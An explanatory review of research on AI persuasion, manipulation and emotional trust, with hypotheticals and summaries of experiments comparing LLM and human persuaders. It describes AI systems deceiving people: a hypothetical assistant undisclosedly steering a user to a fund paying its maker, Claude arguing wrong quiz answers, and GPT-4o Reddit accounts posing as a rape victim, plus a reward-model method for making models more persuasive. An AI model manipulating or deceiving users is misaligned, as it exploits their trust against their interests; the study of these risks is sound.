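# Personalised AI persuasion and emotional trust in AI assistants

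## The concern, its terms and how persuasion is measured

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that writes and converses. LLMs power both assistants, which are general-purpose systems that people bring tasks, questions and decisions to, and companions, which companies build mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Since about 2022, researchers have run experiments on whether these systems can change people's minds. A more specific concern has grown alongside that work, which is that an AI that talks to each person in private, adapts to what it has learned about them and helps them every day could become a new means of manipulation.

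Suppose an assistant has helped a man with his tax return, his mother's medicines and a bad month at work. Its stored notes show that he rents, has some savings and resents his bank. When he asks what to do with the savings, the assistant recommends a fund and describes it as a way to get away from his bank. It doesn't mention that the fund pays the assistant's maker for each new customer. He invests without checking further, because the assistant has never let him down and was kind to him when he was miserable.

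Four things had to happen in that case: the assistant learned about him, it tailored its argument to what it had learned, he trusted it because of its past help and kindness, and that trust served someone else's purpose. Any of the four can fail separately. An assistant may store a great deal about a person without becoming more persuasive by using it. Someone may be fond of an assistant and still check its financial advice, and the assistant's maker may have nothing to sell.

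The harm can also occur without every link. If the assistant had recommended the fund in a generic paragraph, he might still have bought it, and the personal data would have made no difference. Evidence against one link therefore does not rule out the others. Similarly, proof that a chatbot can persuade strangers in an experiment does not show that trust contributes to the persuasion.

### Persuasion and manipulation

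Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in their survey of the experiments, *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, define persuasion as an intentional attempt to change a person's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a chosen direction. This definition covers both fair and unfair methods. Some writers use the word more narrowly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, limits it to influence through reasons that people can inspect and reject, and distinguishes it from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The broad definition suits the evidence better because questionnaires measure changes of mind regardless of their cause.

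Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can assess. This is close to a definition that the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main accounts into those that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each leaves out some cases. Nagging and guilt trips are manipulative, yet the target usually sees what is going on, so manipulation need not be hidden. Emotional blackmail can work without creating a false belief. Rudinow's definition covers more of these cases because it includes both deception and the exploitation of weakness, but it doesn't explain what the cases have in common, and some philosophers doubt that any strict definition will do. Two borderline cases matter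 a good deal for AI.

Choosing a truthful argument because it suits the listener looks like ordinary persuasion. For example, a campaign for a charge on cars entering the city centre might use a chatbot that talks to a father about his son's asthma and to a shopkeeper about quicker deliveries. Everything it tells them is true, and each man gets a relevant reason that he can check. Good teachers and doctors choose their examples in the same way.

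The chatbot's persuasion could become manipulation through omission or insincerity. If it does not mention that the shopkeeper's own van would be charged, its selection of true facts misleads him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that a speaker can manipulate with accurate information by choosing what to include. On insincerity, the political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion in a democracy rule out appeals to reasons that the persuader does not accept. A campaign that gives ten thousand voters ten thousand different reasons, each chosen for its persuasive effect, can hardly accept them all. Dowding's standard would also condemn a fair amount of human politics, so it is probably too strict as a test of manipulation, but an LLM makes the practice much cheaper.

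In a variation on this example, the chatbot makes the same truthful case for the charge but waits for an evening when a woman's messages show that she is lonely. This is manipulation on Rudinow's definition, since it plays on a weakness. Those who define manipulation as hidden influence would mostly agree, because she has no easy way of finding out why the message came when it did. It is less clear whether this counts as manipulation on the trickery accounts. She ends up with no false belief, but if she agrees in order to keep a pleasant conversation going, her agreement has nothing to do with the merits of the charge.

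The answer seems to depend on whether her loneliness is a reason for what the assistant suggests. If an assistant had suggested a local choir that same evening, her loneliness would have been a reason for the suggestion. It is not a reason for a congestion charge, and only lowers her resistance to the idea. One possible defence is that every message has to arrive at some time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence with the example of a passenger on a packed underground train, who cannot help bumping into people but may not use that as cover for shoving a rival out of the door. A good outcome does not settle the question either, since manipulating someone for their own good can still wrong them.

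### Personalisation, trust and reliance

Personalisation, or tailoring, means adapting a message to facts about the individual who receives it. These facts vary widely, from a person's age and party to their personality or their stated reason for holding a view. Microtargeting is a related, older practice in political and commercial campaigns, which use data to choose or write messages for narrow groups. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) singles out one variety of personalisation, contextualisation, which puts a message in a setting that is meaningful to the recipient. For example, an assistant might explain flood defences to a keen gardener in terms of drainage. Two experiments on "personalisation" may therefore have tested quite different things, and the failure of one kind of tailoring is little evidence about whether another works.

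The distinction between cognitive and emotional trust comes from research on working life. In *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, McAllister (1995) surveyed 194 managers and professionals about their colleagues. He distinguished trust based on a colleague's competence and reliability from trust based on mutual care and concern. Applied to machines, cognitive trust is willingness to depend on an assistant because one judges it competent and reliable, while emotional trust is willingness to depend on it because of feelings of closeness, care or security.

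McAllister expected people to see a colleague as reliable before trusting them emotionally, since people tend to read favours from a colleague without a track record as ingratiation. Later the order can reverse. Once people firmly believe that a colleague cares about them, they discount or explain away lapses, and their emotional trust can last even when the evidence that started it no longer holds. If the same is true of assistants, users could forgive a bad recommendation after a year of good help.

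The idea of emotional trust between colleagues applies only imperfectly to machines. Colleagues earn this trust largely by doing things their job does not require, whereas an assistant's kindness is part of the product. Some philosophers go further and argue that trusting AI is a conceptual mistake, because software has no good will to trust. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) reply in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that people still treat AI systems as things they can trust, which is enough for studying how AI influences them.

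Measurement is a bigger difficulty. In a 2023 review and meta-analysis, Legood and colleagues concluded that McAllister's definitions and scales do not adequately separate the two bases of trust. So some of what a questionnaire records as emotional trust may be confidence in competence.

Reliance is acting on an assistant's advice, regardless of how one feels about it. The term comes from research on autopilots and industrial control systems. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. They use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do. One of their examples of misplaced trust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours without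 the crew intervening, then ran aground. People can also misjudge whom an assistant is working for. The man with the savings may have made only that mistake and judged his assistant's competence correctly.

These terms overlap in the research literature. Everett and colleagues point out that when a person revises a judgement after advice from an AI, some researchers count that as trust and others as persuasion. A study that measures trust by whether people follow advice cannot show that trust makes them follow it. Yazan and colleagues usefully distinguish persuasion, which is a shift in attitude, from reliance, which is following the advice in a decision. Either can happen without the other. For instance, a person may take an assistant's suggestion on a matter about which they never form an opinion.

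Psychologists often use the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in 1986, to explain how trust could open someone to influence. "Elaboration" means thinking a message through. On the model's central route, people weigh the arguments. On its peripheral route, they lack the motivation or attention to do so and rely on surface cues, such as the speaker's apparent expertise or the number of arguments. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, attitudes that change by the central route last longer, resist counter-argument better and predict behaviour more reliably. Trust can act on both routes. It can serve as a cue ("it has always been right before"), and it can bias how people weigh arguments, because someone who trusts a source will accept its factual claims as premises. It may also affect how carefully people weigh the arguments.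 *Source Attributions and Persuasion* reports experiments in which people who tend to avoid effortful thought scrutinised a message less when they thought its source was honest. A weak argument from a trusted assistant might persuade such people nearly as well as a strong one.

### How experiments measure persuasion

The standard design is a randomised experiment. Suppose 1,000 people rate the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre" from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). A computer then assigns half of them at random to talk with an LLM that has instructions to argue for the charge. The other half talk with the same LLM about houseplants. Everyone rates the statement again straight afterwards, and once more a month later. The average ratings, invented for the purpose, might look like this:

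| Conversation | Before | After | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion charge | 42 | 53 | 48 |
| Houseplants (control) | 42 | 44 | 44 |

The people who discussed the charge moved by 11 points, but the persuasive effect is smaller than that. The control group moved by 2 points without hearing any argument, perhaps because answering the question once had set them thinking, or because the charge was in the news. Subtracting that drift gives

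(53 − 42) − (44 − 42) = 9 points.

Researchers usually report this as an effect of 9 percentage points. A month later the same subtraction gives 6 − 2 = 4 points, so a little under half of the effect has lasted. The subtraction is valid because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in respects that nobody measured. The answers can still be biased, because someone who has just spent ten minutes hearing the case for a charge can guess what answer the researchers want and may give it.

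An average also doesn't show how the change was spread across people. Nine points could mean that everybody shifted by nine, or that 15 people in every 100 shifted by 60 and the rest didn't change. Any estimate has a margin of error too. If the standard deviation of individual changes (a measure of how widely they vary) is 25 points, the standard error of the difference between the groups is 25 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 1.6 points. The true effect then plausibly lies between 6 and 12 points.

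That margin is adequate for testing whether the conversation had any effect, but nowhere near adequate for testing whether personalisation helped. Testing personalisation requires another group, who hear the LLM argue for the charge without any information about them. Researchers then measure the difference in effect between the tailored and untailored conversations. If tailoring adds one point and the scatter is the same, they would need roughly 9,800 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual standard of significance. A study of a few hundred people that finds no benefit from tailoring may have been too small to detect one, though it can still rule out a large benefit.

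The choice of comparison also changes what a study measures. The 9-point difference is relative to a conversation about houseplants, so it measures the effect of being argued with at all. There might be no difference relative to a human arguing the same case. Noels and colleagues find that nearly all studies measure opinion immediately after exposure and that later follow-ups are rare. This leaves a gap in the evidence on trust, because a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot doesn't include the weeks of help and kindness that are supposed to matter.

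Not every study measures whether people change their minds. Some ask people to rate how persuasive a message is, which is quick and cheap. Noels and colleagues class these ratings as a proxy, along with ratings of the source's credibility and measures of engagement. A reader can rate a leaflet highly because it is well written and still oppose the charge as much as before. Other researchers replace the human participants with LLMs playing voters or customers, assuming that these simulations resist and yield to persuasion as real people do.

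A change in attitude may not lead to action. The woman whose rating went from 42 to 53 may never sign a petition, and if she was never going to vote, her new opinion won't affect the election result. When researchers measure action, percentage points refer to the share of people who acted, not to distance along a rating scale. If 10 per cent of the control group sign a petition and 13 per cent of the persuaded group do, the effect is 3 percentage points, which someone writing a press release could also truthfully call a 30 per cent increase. Neither figure is comparable with a 9-point change in attitude.

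Experimenters pay participants to talk to a chatbot, but outside the laboratory a persuader must also get people's attention, which Simon argues is harder than persuading them once they are listening. This obstacle is much lower for an assistant that people already consult every day than for a campaign that wants strangers to open its chatbot.

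## How AI persuaders compare with human persuaders

An AI may be more persuasive than an unrelated conversation about houseplants but less persuasive than a person arguing the same case. Researchers have compared AI and human persuaders directly since about 2021. In the earliest comparisons, the AI usually wrote a single block of text. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote short messages in favour of vaccination, and participants read either one of those or one by a human writer. The models were about as persuasive as ordinary people, and sometimes slightly less so.

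Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, searched for direct comparisons of AI and human persuaders published by May 2025. Seven studies met their criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate results. The meta-analysis pooled these results using Hedges' g, which is the AI's average score minus the humans', divided by the standard deviation of the scores and slightly corrected for sample size. The pooled value was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. If the standard deviation on a 0–100 attitude scale is 25, that is half a point in the AI's favour, with a range from about one point in the humans' favour to a little over two in the AI's.

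By the usual estimate, about three-quarters of the variation among the 12 results behind that average came from real differences between the studies, and the rest from sampling error. So AI was probably more persuasive than humans in some settings and less persuasive in others. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the choice of AI model, the format or the topic explained the differences. None had a detectable effect by itself, but a statistical model that included all three accounted for 82 per cent of the variation between studies. In that model, AI did better relative to humans in conversations than in one-off messages, and on health than on politics.

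But that statistical model estimates six numbers from 12 results, so it could easily be fitting chance patterns in the sample. It also implies that GPT-3 is more persuasive than its much stronger successor GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The advantage of conversation is the most plausible of these findings, since a system that can reply can answer a person's actual objection, but seven studies are too few to establish it.

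Most of these studies compared AI with people who don't persuade for a living. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) instead tested GPT-4's messages against those of professional political consultants, on 4,955 Americans. The messages argued for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. For some of GPT-4's messages, the researchers told it to role-play a partisan by adopting one party's beliefs and language without naming the party. They expected readers to find messages more convincing when the role matched their own party. On average, neither matching the reader's party nor role-playing at all made a detectable difference. GPT-4 may have imitated partisans poorly, as readers identified the intended party only 46 per cent of the time.

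Even without an assigned role, GPT-4's messages beat the consultants' by 3 points when arguing for a position and by a little over 2 when arguing against one. Almost all of that lead came from messages associated with the American right, such as the claim that elections are rigged. On the opposite side of each issue, GPT-4 and the consultants were about level. The lead may therefore reflect these consultants' weak messages for the right as much as any strength of GPT-4.

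### A quiz with money at stake

Early studies often gave their human persuaders little reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid theirs for results. They gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. The persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. The quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

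People chose the answer that Claude was pushing 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for the human persuaders. These figures mix persuasion with prior agreement, because someone who already knows the right answer will choose it whatever the persuader says. Comparing accuracy with that of the people who worked alone gives a clearer picture:

| Quiz takers | Correct when pushed towards the right answer (%) | Correct when pushed towards the wrong answer (%) |
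|---|---|---|
| With a human persuader | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| With Claude | 82.4 | 55.1 |
| Alone (no persuader) | 70.2 | 70.2 |

The human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in either direction. Claude raised it by 12.2 points when it was truthful and lowered it by 15.1 when it was deceptive. Claude's larger effect when deceptive may be partly due to the starting point, since a group that gets 70 per cent right unaided has more room to fall than to rise. The researchers did not need a trick to get round Claude's safeguards and make it mislead people.

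In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, outperformed human persuaders only at deception. On the types of question common to both studies, people followed DeepSeek's truthful advice about as often as the human persuaders' (92 and 90 per cent), but they followed its deceptive advice more often (35 against 28 per cent). The follow-up had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first study. This means participants in the comparison were not randomly assigned to an AI or a human persuader.

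On the first question, people were about 13 percentage points more likely to follow Claude than a human persuader, and this gap shrank by about a point per question. The decline was clear only on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80 per cent sure of a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

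Liu and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but it suggests that people quickly stop trusting an AI they have caught misleading them. Catching it was fairly easy in this quiz, because Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time and people knew some of the answers. An assistant that misled its user once in a hundred conversations, on matters the user couldn't check, might keep its influence much longer.

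### Debaters, canvassers and newer models

The persuaders in the quiz could earn money but had no special skill. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against much stronger human persuaders. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting the data.

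The first three experiments used the standard before-and-after design. Persuaders discussed British policy proposals with participants in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. A computer randomly chose a human or an AI as the persuader, and participants weren't told which they had. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

The AI persuaders were leading commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were told to rely on information, a strategy that had worked best when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studied more than 76,000 people.

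The table shows how much more each human group persuaded people than the control conversation did, and how far the AI outperformed that group, both in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000; about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
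| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; the same prizes; about 8 hours of paid research; choice of issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; the same prizes; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth in a four-round contest among 1,154 members of the public. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

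The debaters had nearly twice the effect of random laypeople, so skill and preparation mattered. The AI's effect was still higher, at just under 13 points. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, perhaps because canvassers are used to talking to people in person.

Because an average can hide a few exceptional people, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately. The best, a debater, reached 9.9 points, 4 below the AI's figure in that analysis. Individual results are noisy, because the laypeople held only about eight to 11 conversations each and the debaters about 18. The researchers therefore used a method that pulls each estimate towards the average for its group, which also makes exceptional people harder to spot. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about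 16 if every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI.

The AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders on all ten policy issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal. The lead was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th. This may be partly because someone who starts at 80 on a 100-point scale has little room to move up, whether the persuader is an AI or a human.

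These results are much more favourable to AI than the 2025 meta-analysis. Most of the models are newer, but the tests also differed. In these experiments, all the AI persuaders held live conversations and used a strategy that earlier research had found effective. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from better models.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Human persuaders might improve by studying the AI that beat them, as chess players did with chess programs. Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back, and 43 returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. A purpose-built tool let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's views, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

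The coached debaters then wrote messages that were 19 per cent longer and made about 1.6 more checkable factual claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent. The AI's lead over them was 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 over the uncoached debaters when the researchers analysed each experiment's AI results separately. The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling the AI's results across three experiments. The debaters improved by only about 1 point, and the margin of error includes zero, so some of the narrowing seems to come from the AI doing slightly worse the second time.

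The researchers also handicapped the AI. In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. For the handicapped version, the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each message and told it to write about 51 words. The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers reset it every day with a formula:

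next target = (51 − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here *p* is the share of planned conversations already collected and *M* is the average message length so far. If the models had averaged 57 words by the halfway point, the next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 57) ÷ 0.5, or 45 words, to bring the final average back to 51. In practice, the models' messages averaged 55 words, close to the debaters' average.

When the AI was limited to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. It and the coached debaters differed by 0.0 points, with a plausible range from 1.7 in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's. The unrestricted AI beat the restricted version by 4.2 points. So the AI's advantage over the best human group depended on how much and how fast it could write, not on making better use of 50 words.

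### Why more text might persuade more

Restricting the AI to short messages leaves room for fewer facts, but also for fewer examples and less attention to what the other person has just said. Hackenburg and colleagues think the facts are what mattered. They used an automated system to measure claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader made in a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the restricted AI about 12.

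Participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the researchers restricted the AI, ratings of its arguments and of how much participants had learned both fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

The researchers also compared 13 groups of conversations, each with a different kind of persuader or from a different experiment. Average claim density, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect between these groups. On this scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for claim density, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasive effect between humans and the unrestricted AI.

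This evidence is suggestive, but nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make more or fewer claims. Persuaders who make more claims also write more, and they may be better prepared or more fluent. Claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, which makes length a less likely explanation. But there are only 13 group averages, and many other traits could vary with claim density.

The handicapped AI also fits the theory poorly. If 1.6 extra claims are a 54 per cent increase, the debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. The handicapped AI made more than twice that many but was no more persuasive than the debaters. When the researchers included it in their analysis, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than an AI making the same number of claims, though this difference could be chance. The number of claims may matter less than the overall pattern implies,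 or the debaters may have used theirs better.

These conversations gave little support to two other explanations for the AI's lead. In the quiz, Liu and colleagues had traced part of Claude's lead to words expressing total conviction, such as "absolutely" and "completely", but Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI persuaders used fewer such words than the humans did. Humans also did no better when they relied less on facts. In 71 per cent of human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or open questions than on information, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and the AI still led by 6.0 points.

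If the number of claims does matter, it is important to know why. A person who hears 37 claims may have more good reasons to change their mind, or be more likely to hear the one argument that suits them. They may also take the number itself as a sign that the case is strong, which would make it a surface cue in the elaboration likelihood model. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

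The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Listeners who can't tell true claims from false ones aren't really assessing the reasons they are given, even if the conversation feels like an exchange of reasons.

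### Donations

The results so far concern opinions or quiz answers, but the fourth experiment measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, and the human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

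Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 per cent of the bonus and the AI by 21.3 per cent. The difference was 14.7 percentage points, or just under 15 pence per person. This was partly because more people donated (6.0 percentage points more than with the canvassers) and partly because those who donated gave more.

Other work by several of the same researchers counts against claim density as the explanation here. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), how much people felt they had learned from a conversation correlated strongly with how much their attitudes changed, but not with whether they acted. Telling the AI to supply information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign a petition. For the donation experiment, the researchers therefore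 gave Claude the narrower instruction to explain, with concrete facts, what an individual donation achieves. These facts may affect people differently from facts about the general merits of a policy.

Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, from emotional appeal to helping them plan how to give. Ratings this uniform may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, so they don't establish which techniques persuaded people.

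The stakes were also tiny. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that the paper overstates this result because giving away part of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. That seems right about the size of the effect, since people may part easily with a small windfall they received minutes earlier. But both kinds of persuader were asking for the same small sums, so the low stakes don't by themselves explain why the AI raised more.

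### What remained months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's remaining effect was detectable (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3), but the humans' was not. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human.

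A shift that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. The AI's effect also did not appear to fade faster than the humans'. There was reason to expect that it would, because the AI's long, rapid messages gave people less chance to think up counter-arguments, and attitudes that people adopt without much thought tend not to last. About 14 per cent of the AI's original effect remained, compared with about 5 per cent of the humans', but the humans' figure is too uncertain to conclude that AI persuasion lasts better.

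About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants received another £1 and the same choice about donating it. The researchers detected no remaining effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

Fading on this scale seriously limits a campaign that gets one conversation with each voter, unless that conversation takes place just before the vote. It matters less to a persuader who can talk to the same person again. None of these experiments had the same AI return to the subject week after week, so it is unknown whether repetition would maintain the effect, strengthen it or tire people.

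### From paid conversations to ordinary life

Simon's point about the difficulty of getting attention applies here, since Hackenburg and colleagues paid people about £12 an hour to take part in the conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's superiority in such studies has not turned into real-world persuasion, mainly because attention is hard to get. Suppose a chatbot shifts people by 13 points but only one person in 100 stays for the conversation, while a canvasser shifts people by 7 points and one in ten stays. Averaged over everyone they approach, the chatbot's effect would be 0.13 points and the canvasser's 0.7. Linch counts skills such as gaining attention and building relationships as part of persuasion, and on that basis places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional.

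One test outside the laboratory points the other way. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts did better than about 98 per cent of the forum's human users. In a test by OpenAI, where contractors only rated the quality of written arguments, the same model had done better than about 78 per cent. The Reddit accounts also lied about who they were, in one case posing as a rape victim. The experiment was widely criticised as unethical, but a dishonest persuader would feel free to use the same methods, which ordinary laboratory studies leave out. Still, the forum's users had asked to hear opposing arguments, so the accounts did not have to win their attention first.

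The experiments also restricted persuaders to text, which probably favours the AI. No human can type 294 words in a second, and the experimenters disabled pasting, so the canvassers and debaters couldn't use prepared answers as they might in a real text campaign. They also couldn't use voice, face or physical presence, though it is unclear how much difference these would make. Hackenburg and colleagues cite large studies in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots were more persuasive on immigration than short videos of human advocates, but viewers couldn't ask the advocates questions. None of these experiments compared the AI with a skilled person in the same room as the listener, which would be a fair test.

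The participants also didn't know the people trying to persuade them. Much ordinary persuasion happens between people who know each other, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages from friends can be unusually effective. A debater who is less persuasive than an AI when talking to a stranger might well be more persuasive than the AI when talking to his sister. But the AI was also a stranger to the participants and had never helped them with anything.

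## What makes a conversation with an AI persuasive

The AI that beat the debaters was told to rely on information because a larger study had already compared several ways of making an LLM persuasive. In that study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 LLMs and 707 political positions. A total of 42,357 people took part, some more than once, so the participant counts for the three experiments add up to 76,977.

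The study used the standard before-and-after design. Participants could stop after two turns without losing pay, yet conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The models are now old, so the relative strength of the methods matters more than how persuasive any one model was.

### Conversation and written messages

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. These messages moved opinion by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote them and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, did. Conversations moved opinion by 2.9 points more than messages with GPT-4o and by 3.6 points more with GPT-4.5.

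The conversations may have been more persuasive than the one-way messages because they were longer, rather than because they were interactive. A nine-minute conversation can contain far more than 200 words, and nobody in the study read a one-way message as long as a typical conversation. The result still shows that a campaign would gain by replacing a short leaflet with a chatbot, provided people were willing to talk to it.

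A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. In the later experiments with debaters, a much smaller share remained after five to ten months. This is consistent with the effect continuing to fade, although the two studies used different models and issues.

### Model size and further training

The study's measure of model size is the computing power used in initial training, which varied more than ten-thousandfold across the models. Each tenfold increase was associated with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. If that trend continued, a model 100 times the size of the leading models of early 2025 would score about 3.2 points higher than the 10.6 those models achieved.

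The best evidence on size comes from open models, which anyone can download and modify. Hackenburg and colleagues gave these models identical further training in ordinary conversation, so that size was the main difference between them, and found that persuasion rose by 1.8 points with each tenfold increase in size. Commercial models are harder to compare because each company uses its own unpublished methods for further training. Among these, larger models were not reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached 11.8 points, ahead of GPT-4.5 (10.5) and xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), which are both probably much larger.

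That version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which was apparently the same size. OpenAI presumably didn't make its changes to win political arguments, so a company could make its assistant considerably more persuasive by accident.

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. One method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains an LLM to imitate examples. They used about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The training added only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

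The other method, which worked better, uses a reward model, a second AI system that scores the first one's possible replies. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading LLM drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to move the person's opinion most.

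Suppose a woman says she might support a congestion charge if the buses were better. One draft repeats the argument about air pollution, and the reward model predicts she would end up at 47 on the scale. Another explains which bus routes the charge would pay for, and the predicted score is 52. She sees only the second draft. After she answers, the LLM writes 12 new drafts and the selection starts again. This process does not train the persuading LLM.

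Two open models from Meta, a small and a large Llama, achieved 7.3 points without this way of selecting replies and gained 2.3 more with it. The small one rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were more alike and gave the reward model less to choose between.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with modest computing resources could build a highly persuasive AI and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. The small Llama can run on a laptop, but the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, and training it required tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Anyone copying the method would need a substitute for both, so it would cost more than the size of the Llama suggests.

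A smaller experiment found almost the reverse pattern. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Most of the texts were written by versions of the same small Llama model. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Training it further to favour whichever of two arguments had persuaded people more had no detectable additional effect.

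This is weak evidence against reward models. The pairs came from the same collection of arguments that the Llama had already imitated, so it may have had little left to learn from them. The experiment also measured the benefit of imitation against a version trained only on conspiracy websites, which is a weak baseline. And GPT-4's texts persuaded no better than neutral ones, a result so different from those of other studies that the whole experiment needs repeating.

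### Facts and subtler strategies

In each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the LLM one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The simplest told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to use stories, to stress that many people agree, or to imitate parliamentary debate. Two came from research on how to reach people who disagree:

- Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. The LLM might defend the congestion charge to a traditionalist as a way to protect historic streets.
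- Deep canvassing, which campaigners developed for doorstep conversations, starts by drawing out the listener's views and only then makes an argument.

The most successful instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction. The second-best instruction beat the simplest by 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than giving the LLM no strategy.

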